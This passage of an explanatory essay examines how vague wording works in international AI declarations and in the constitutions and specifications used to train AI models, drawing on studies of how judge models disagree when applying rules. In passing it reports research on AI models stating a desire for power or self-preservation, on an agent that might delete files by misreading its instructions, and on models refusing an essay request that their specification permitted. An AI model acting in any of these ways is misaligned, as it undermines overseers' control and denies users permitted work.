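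The 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is harder to explain with that model. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft, which governments then negotiated. All 193 member states adopted the recommendation, more than twice as many as signed in New Delhi. The United States wasn't a member at the time.

The UNESCO text has about 140 paragraphs, on subjects ranging from education to the environment. Its length is consistent with a process in which every government could ask for its own subject to be included. Yet all the governments, including China, also accepted an unusually direct statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

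Governments may have agreed partly because doing so committed them to little. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and a government can deny that its own programme amounts to mass surveillance. A group of 193 governments can therefore adopt a clear prohibition if its members don't expect anyone to enforce it against them.

### A report that governments cannot rewrite

Governments at Bletchley also backed a report whose text they wouldn't have to agree on. The report, announced in a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would cover the state of the science on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. It became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026.

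Bengio and a team of independent experts write the AI report and have full discretion over its content. An advisory panel, with members nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, can comment on drafts, so a government can argue against a sentence but can't block it. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line.

This also makes it easier to report disagreement. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. A drafter who needed one sentence that everybody accepted might have kept only the shared point that AI at the time lacked the necessary abilities, which would have been true but would have told readers nothing about the dispute.

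The drawback is that governments have less reason to treat the findings as their own. Ministers in Seoul only noted the interim version, although they promised to work together on future reports. In Paris, according to RUSI, the organisers relegated discussion of the full report to a back room. The summit statement doesn't mention the report. Governments find it harder to disregard a climate summary when they have approved every line of it.

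### Do weak texts lead to stronger ones?

People who defend weak declarations argue that they bring governments together and make later agreements possible. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* makes this case for Bletchley. It argues that the realistic alternative was no summit, and that nobody should have expected leaders to stay up until 4am negotiating a binding text. It sees the summit as closer to a conference, which started a conversation that needed to happen.

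China's presence is the strongest example of what participation can bring. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers the decision to invite China politically difficult but correct, since it put China and the United States behind the same declaration. It adds that South Korea and France then organised summits, and that the UN planned a scientific panel building on the one Britain had funded. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* emphasises the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and advise regulators. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

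Most of these results came from the summit itself or from Britain's own spending, not from the declaration's wording. Britain launched its safety institute around the summit and didn't need 27 other countries to agree. The companies in Seoul signed a separate text. A chair can also publish conclusions without negotiating them, as Britain did in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A summit with no joint declaration might therefore have led to the same results, although China might have been less interested in coming.

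If weak texts led to stronger ones, we would also expect each summit to build on the last. This happened once, when the Seoul ministers followed Bletchley's general warning about catastrophic harm with a plan, six months later, to define thresholds for severe risk. Their goal of having proposals ready for Paris was the most testable one in any of the summit texts. The Paris statement commends the earlier summits but, as Transformer pointed out, contains no thresholds and no plan for developing them.

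The theory about consensus may explain why the earlier commitments were so easy to drop. A unanimity rule makes an existing text hard to weaken, but each summit host started a new document. A country that wanted to keep the thresholds could only refuse to sign the new text, which wouldn't have restored them. If governments want commitments to accumulate, they might do better to amend one standing declaration than to write a new one every year.

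Texts from outside the summits provide better evidence for the defence. The EU's expert group lost its argument over red lines in 2019, but the EU's AI Act later banned social scoring. The Act's definition of an AI system also closely follows the OECD's. Lawmakers can reuse a definition or a list of concerns even when the original text wasn't binding. It's hard to know how much the earlier texts contributed, since the people who wanted a ban on social scoring in 2019 would presumably have kept asking for one without them.

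The New Delhi declaration may prove useful in a similar way. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. Others see the lack of enforcement as the main problem. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that a declaration's value depends on its follow-through, and recommends that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI add measurable indicators. Because the text the United States signed was entirely voluntary, adding indicators to the next one could lose the American signature, which made the New Delhi declaration notable.

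Narrower agreements might avoid some of this. RUSI warns against combining extreme risks, social harms and economic growth in a single summit, because the result would be weaker on all three. It recommends separate talks on security, where the United States and China both have a lot to lose from criminals using powerful models. With separate talks, governments give up the chance to trade concessions across subjects, but a dispute about diversity or the environment can't block an agreement on bioweapons.

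Britain will soon test whether a large group of countries can still accept firm wording. On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. By custom, the presiding country prepares G20 texts and the members adopt them by consensus, so Britain would probably write the draft, and the United States, China and the other members could each object to it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The firmness of the final text will probably depend on whether "must" and "always" survive the negotiations.

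## What does vague wording do once a model is trained on it?

Governments can disagree for years about what a vague declaration means after signing it, but a company that trains a model on a vague principle has to settle on an interpretation much sooner, because each training example is judged against the principle. Usually another model judges the examples using its own interpretation, and the new model learns from those judgments. If the drafters never agreed on what the principle meant, training can settle the question without any of them noticing.

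### How a sentence becomes a behaviour

Anthropic keeps some of its current training methods private, but Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe an earlier version in detail. It has five steps:

1. People or a language model write a large number of questions that test for some trait, such as a stated desire for power.
2. A model writes two answers to each question.
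3. Another model, acting as a judge, sees the question, both answers and a written principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
4. The researchers train a preference model, which gives answers a numerical score, to match the judge's estimates.
5. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning to give answers that score well.

Only the judge reads the principle, and the assistant learns from the judge's estimates of which answer is better. If the judge gives one answer a 95% chance of being better, the assistant learns a clear preference for it. If a vague principle leaves the judge at 50%, the assistant learns almost nothing from that pair. But the judge might also reach 95% by reading the principle in a way the drafters never intended, and the assistant would learn that reading just as well. This problem is harder to notice because the training data look consistent.

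Carlsmith, speaking about Claude's constitution, accepts that the judge has the power to decide what a vague word means. If the constitution asks Claude to be ethical, then "ethical" in some sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean when it produces the training data.

### How often do readers disagree about a rule?

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They gave five openly available models a rule and a real ChatGPT conversation, and asked whether the response complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one under which the response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

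Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers reworded the rules. Anthropic's original rules were for choosing the better of two responses, and the researchers rewrote them as absolute requirements starting with "Your response must". If a response must indicate a desire for humanity's benefit, a strict reader would say a soup recipe breaks the rule, while a relaxed one would say the rule doesn't apply. A judge comparing two soup recipes wouldn't face quite the same problem, though it might still have little basis for choosing.

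To measure disagreement, He and colleagues use entropy, a quantity from information theory:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of readers who give each verdict. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the readers split evenly. If five readers split four to one, entropy is 0.72.

The researchers borrowed two remedies from law. One is to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, for example by its literal text or by its purpose. They tried 12 such instructions on the five rules that had divided the models most. For all five rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no instruction. But the best instruction varied from rule to rule, and only a few of the 12 helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

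The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, a larger one judged conversations under each wording using all 12 ways of interpreting it, and the researchers kept the wordings that produced the least disagreement. These are three of the five results, measured on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting process hadn't used:

| Original duty | Entropy | Revised duty | Entropy |
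|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

The average score of 0.413 before the revision is about what twelve readers would get if one of them disagreed with the other eleven in every conversation. The score after the revision is what they would get if that happened in about 8% of conversations.

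These are large improvements, but the first two revisions also require less. The new rules are clearer partly because they replace a positive duty with a prohibition that almost every response obeys. For example, a soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it satisfies a rule against condoning it. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, although the researchers point out that requiring a response to denounce torture is different from forbidding it to approve of torture. In the terms used for safety frameworks and declarations, the rewriting made the rules less vague but also somewhat less ambitious.

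The third revision is harder to explain, because "reduce global risks" isn't obviously clearer than "minimize overall threats". All twelve readings came from a single model, so the new wording may just suit that model. As He and colleagues acknowledge, agreement among the readings also doesn't show that they match what the rule's writers meant.

Making every rule clear still wouldn't settle how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared methods of reaching a decision from the same list of principles. One method gave the whole list to a language model, another took a majority vote among the principles, and another followed the most reliable principle that applied. According to Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, the methods agreed only 73% of the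 time. Since each decision was between two options, random choices would have agreed about half the time.

None of these researchers trained an assistant on the rules, so their results show how judges differ, and we have to infer the effect on an assistant's behaviour. Models are also an imperfect substitute for people. Dong and colleagues asked people and simulated readers to apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies, and the two groups' rankings of the policies by ambiguity correlated moderately (0.48). This mismatch matters less for training than it would for a law, because the rules are usually interpreted by a model during training.

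### When models share a specification but behave differently

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in a specification by finding requests that models answer differently. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice, and put them to twelve models from four companies.

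Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so the most useful comparison is among five OpenAI models that the company meant to follow the same Model Spec. Three models, one of which was also among the five, judged each answer against the Spec by majority vote. All five OpenAI models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. The rate rose with the amount of disagreement, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

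Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the Spec, the Spec itself may be at fault. This is a reasonable inference for some of their scenarios, where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. But the overall pattern may arise because the questions that divide the models are harder, and models make more mistakes on hard questions even when the rules are clear. The five models also differed in size and training.

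The checkers' disagreements are more direct evidence of vagueness, since they were reading the same text and the same answers. They flagged between 36% and 48% of answers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

Models can also agree when a specification's rules conflict. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and its own example has the model help with a tobacco business without moralising. The models may have relied instead on the Spec's rules about factual accuracy. A search for disagreement between models would miss this conflict because they all resolved it in the same way.

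### Using disagreement to repair a definition

Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on detecting harmful conversations at the technology company Cisco, turned this kind of search into a drafting method in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. When models from different vendors get different results from the same definition, an AI system traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a correction for a person to accept or reject. They use different vendors because related models may miss the same problems.

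The researchers' definition of harassment grew from a paragraph to more than 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. Under the short definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. Under the long one they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. The researchers estimate that harassment occurs in only about nine of every 1,000 conversations, so the models had originally disagreed more than twice as often as harassment occurred.

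The reduction may partly reflect a narrower definition. Under the long version, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and two models that both flag very little will seldom disagree. A precise rule can also be wrong. An earlier version excluded political criticism of public figures, so it missed many requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, which human reviewers considered harassment.

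Longer definitions also work only if the reader can follow them. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, often reacted to harmful words and overlooked the exclusions. Three human reviewers also had trouble with a long definition of non-violent crime, failing to agree on 301 of every 1,000 test conversations, while three leading models given the same definition failed to agree on 84.

Even the leading models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories tested. In most of the disagreements the researchers examined, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and choosing between the provisions depended on how suspicious to be of the user. The definitions specified how cautiously to flag, using levels such as "high", but the models interpreted those levels differently, so the drafters had moved some of the vagueness into a new term.

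This study is about labelling, where every conversation gets a yes or no. An assistant also has to decide what to say, and a specification with a 300-line definition for every situation the assistant might meet would be enormous.

### The case for leaving words undefined

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues replaced a list of specific principles with a single general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They compared it with principles that targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. A preference model trained on the general principle rejected answers showing those traits nearly as well as one trained on the specific principles. In comparisons, people found the resulting assistant almost as harmless as one trained on more detailed rules. It also expressed less desire for power than an assistant trained on a standard constitution.

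But the general principle may not have been very vague for these questions. One test checked whether the model would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals, and few people would think that answer was best for humanity. The result is much weaker evidence about questions on which people disagree, such as whether an assistant should help with a legal but unhealthy plan. Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed principles gave them finer control over particular harms, and warned that using a single principle leaves an opaque model to settle important value questions.

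Carlsmith argues more generally against defining everything. Capable models have already learned how people use words like "honest" and "reasonable" from an enormous amount of human writing. A definition replaces that understanding with whatever the drafter managed to write down, which is often worse, and a model that obeys a poor definition becomes, in effect, less intelligent. Philosophers have long tried to reduce common-sense morality to rules, and someone who followed their rules would often act worse than someone who used ordinary judgment.

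Carlsmith also thinks borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. The harm usually shrinks as cases move from obvious lies to tactful omissions, so the exact boundary isn't worth much effort. If drafters care about a particular borderline case, they can add it as an example without defining the whole concept.

This works well for white lies but less well for dangerous information. A question about a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The request is borderline because the reader can't tell which, but the stakes are very high. Knowing a word's ordinary meaning also doesn't help when people disagree about how to apply it, as they do with "objective" or "harmful".

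The constitution acknowledges that relying on judgment also makes Claude less predictable. Carlsmith describes the evidence behind such choices as thin and often unpublished.

### OpenAI's view and its compliance tests

OpenAI thinks "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable, act more independently and reach more people. If a chatbot misreads "avoid side effects", it writes a bad answer that the user can ignore, but an agent might delete files before anyone checks. Millions of copies of the same model could all make that mistake.

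Carlsmith and OpenAI could both be right, because they are mostly concerned with different things. A more capable model is better at working out what the drafters meant, so it makes fewer mistakes. But it is also given more to do, so each mistake does more harm. And when the drafters meant different things, even a more capable model has no single intention to find.

OpenAI uses 596 short conversations, which cover 225 specific clauses, to test whether its models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passes if its median grade is 6 or 7.

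| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, although the older ones were tested against a text that had changed since their training. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, and it may have used the same interpretation of the rules to write and grade its answers. The test uses simple, everyday requests, so it provides little evidence about borderline ones, where vague wording matters most.

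In theory, OpenAI's grader needs only the Spec to judge a response, but Guo and Wolfe found that it was more accurate when it also had a short note on what compliance means in each conversation. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to only ever reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the note, any response other than one haiku fails. This suggests that the Spec's wording doesn't always make the intended answer clear enough, even to a strong model.

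Outside tests give similar totals. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained its model better, because the companies' texts differ and a vague rule is easier to satisfy than a precise one. Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure this. Those reports would be more useful if they included how often the graders disagreed.

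### One request, two readings

One of the requests in Zhang and colleagues' study shows what a definition can and can't do. A parent who is homeschooling asks for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The model supplies a detailed curriculum without either subject. The Spec asks for factual accuracy and reliability, and two of the checkers disagreed about whether the answer complied:

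- OpenAI's o3 passed it, because the curriculum contained no false statements and the parent was entitled to ask for it.
- Claude 4 Sonnet failed it, because deliberately leaving out two well-established theories gives an inaccurate picture of science.

If vague wording has two defensible readings and judges split evenly between them during training, the new model learns no consistent policy on the requests affected. If one judge does all the grading, the model learns that judge's view.

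Suppose the drafters add a definition: "An answer is accurate if it says nothing false. Leaving out a topic at the user's request is not an inaccuracy." The curriculum now passes, and most judges would probably agree. But the definition would also allow a medicine leaflet to leave out side effects at the manufacturer's request, which is a worse problem than the one the drafters solved. Carlsmith describes this danger.

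They could instead add a worked case. The good response would supply the curriculum and mention that college biology courses usually assume some knowledge of evolution. The bad responses would refuse or say nothing about college. This would show the model how to handle the parent's request without permitting the leaflet. The model would still have to decide which other requests are similar, such as one for a company history that omits a lawsuit.

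Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to how courts work. A legal rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases, and later judges extend the pattern. By this comparison, a model would learn little from one worked case, but several that differ in important ways would show it what the drafters care about. A second case about the medicine leaflet, for example, would show that omissions matter more when they could injure someone.

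### Is the vagueness deliberate, or does it hide a dispute?

The drafters of the accuracy rule might have left it vague for either of two reasons. They might agree about both the curriculum and the leaflet but be unable to write a rule that covers both. Leaving the matter to the model's judgment then makes sense, because the model will see details of each request that the drafters can't foresee. Or the drafters might disagree, with half thinking that parents should decide what their children learn and half thinking that the children's education comes first. Knowing more about the request wouldn't settle that disagreement, so a vague rule just lets the judge model choose between the two views.

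Dong and colleagues' measure of ambiguity offers a way to tell these apart. Each reader gets a score between 0 and 1 for whether a rule permits something, with 0.5 meaning the reader can't tell. If x is the average score, then:

disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The formula gives the maximum disagreement of 1 both when ten readers all score 0.5 and when five are sure the answer is yes and five are sure it is no. But it can be separated into two parts, one for uncertainty within individual readers and one for differences between them. Uncertainty accounts for all the disagreement when every reader scores 0.5, and differences account for all of it when the readers are sure but divided.

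A company could use this on its own drafters before it settles the wording, by asking each of them separately to judge the same twenty borderline requests. If they mostly agree, the company can leave the rule general and add a few of the requests as examples. If they are mostly unsure, it may be too early for a firm rule. If they are confident but disagree, the vague wording hides a dispute, and someone should decide it openly or mark the provision as contested, as Beltoft and colleagues propose.

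Dong and colleagues studied public consultations and found no sign that drafters can win more support for a text by hiding a dispute behind vague wording. In four online discussions, three from Austria and one from Taiwan, vaguer statements were no more likely to appeal to both of the main opinion groups. In a British experiment where an AI system wrote compromise statements for small groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer ones, and opponents were hardly any more likely to be won over. These findings are correlations among members of the public, who did not have to reach an agreement. Diplomats and company departments may behave differently, since they can block a text and often have a deadline.

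Outsiders usually can't survey the drafters, but they can look for clues in the text. Drafters who delegate a judgment deliberately tend to give reasons (as in Claude's constitution), list things to weigh (as in OpenAI's guidance on side effects), or state who decides. A bare "appropriate" with no reasons or examples is more suspicious, though it could be careless drafting. He et al. point out that courts can consult records of how legislators arrived at a law, while AI constitutions have no equivalent. Even a short published note on which borderline cases the drafters discussed, and where they disagreed, would help readers tell which kind of vagueness they were looking at.
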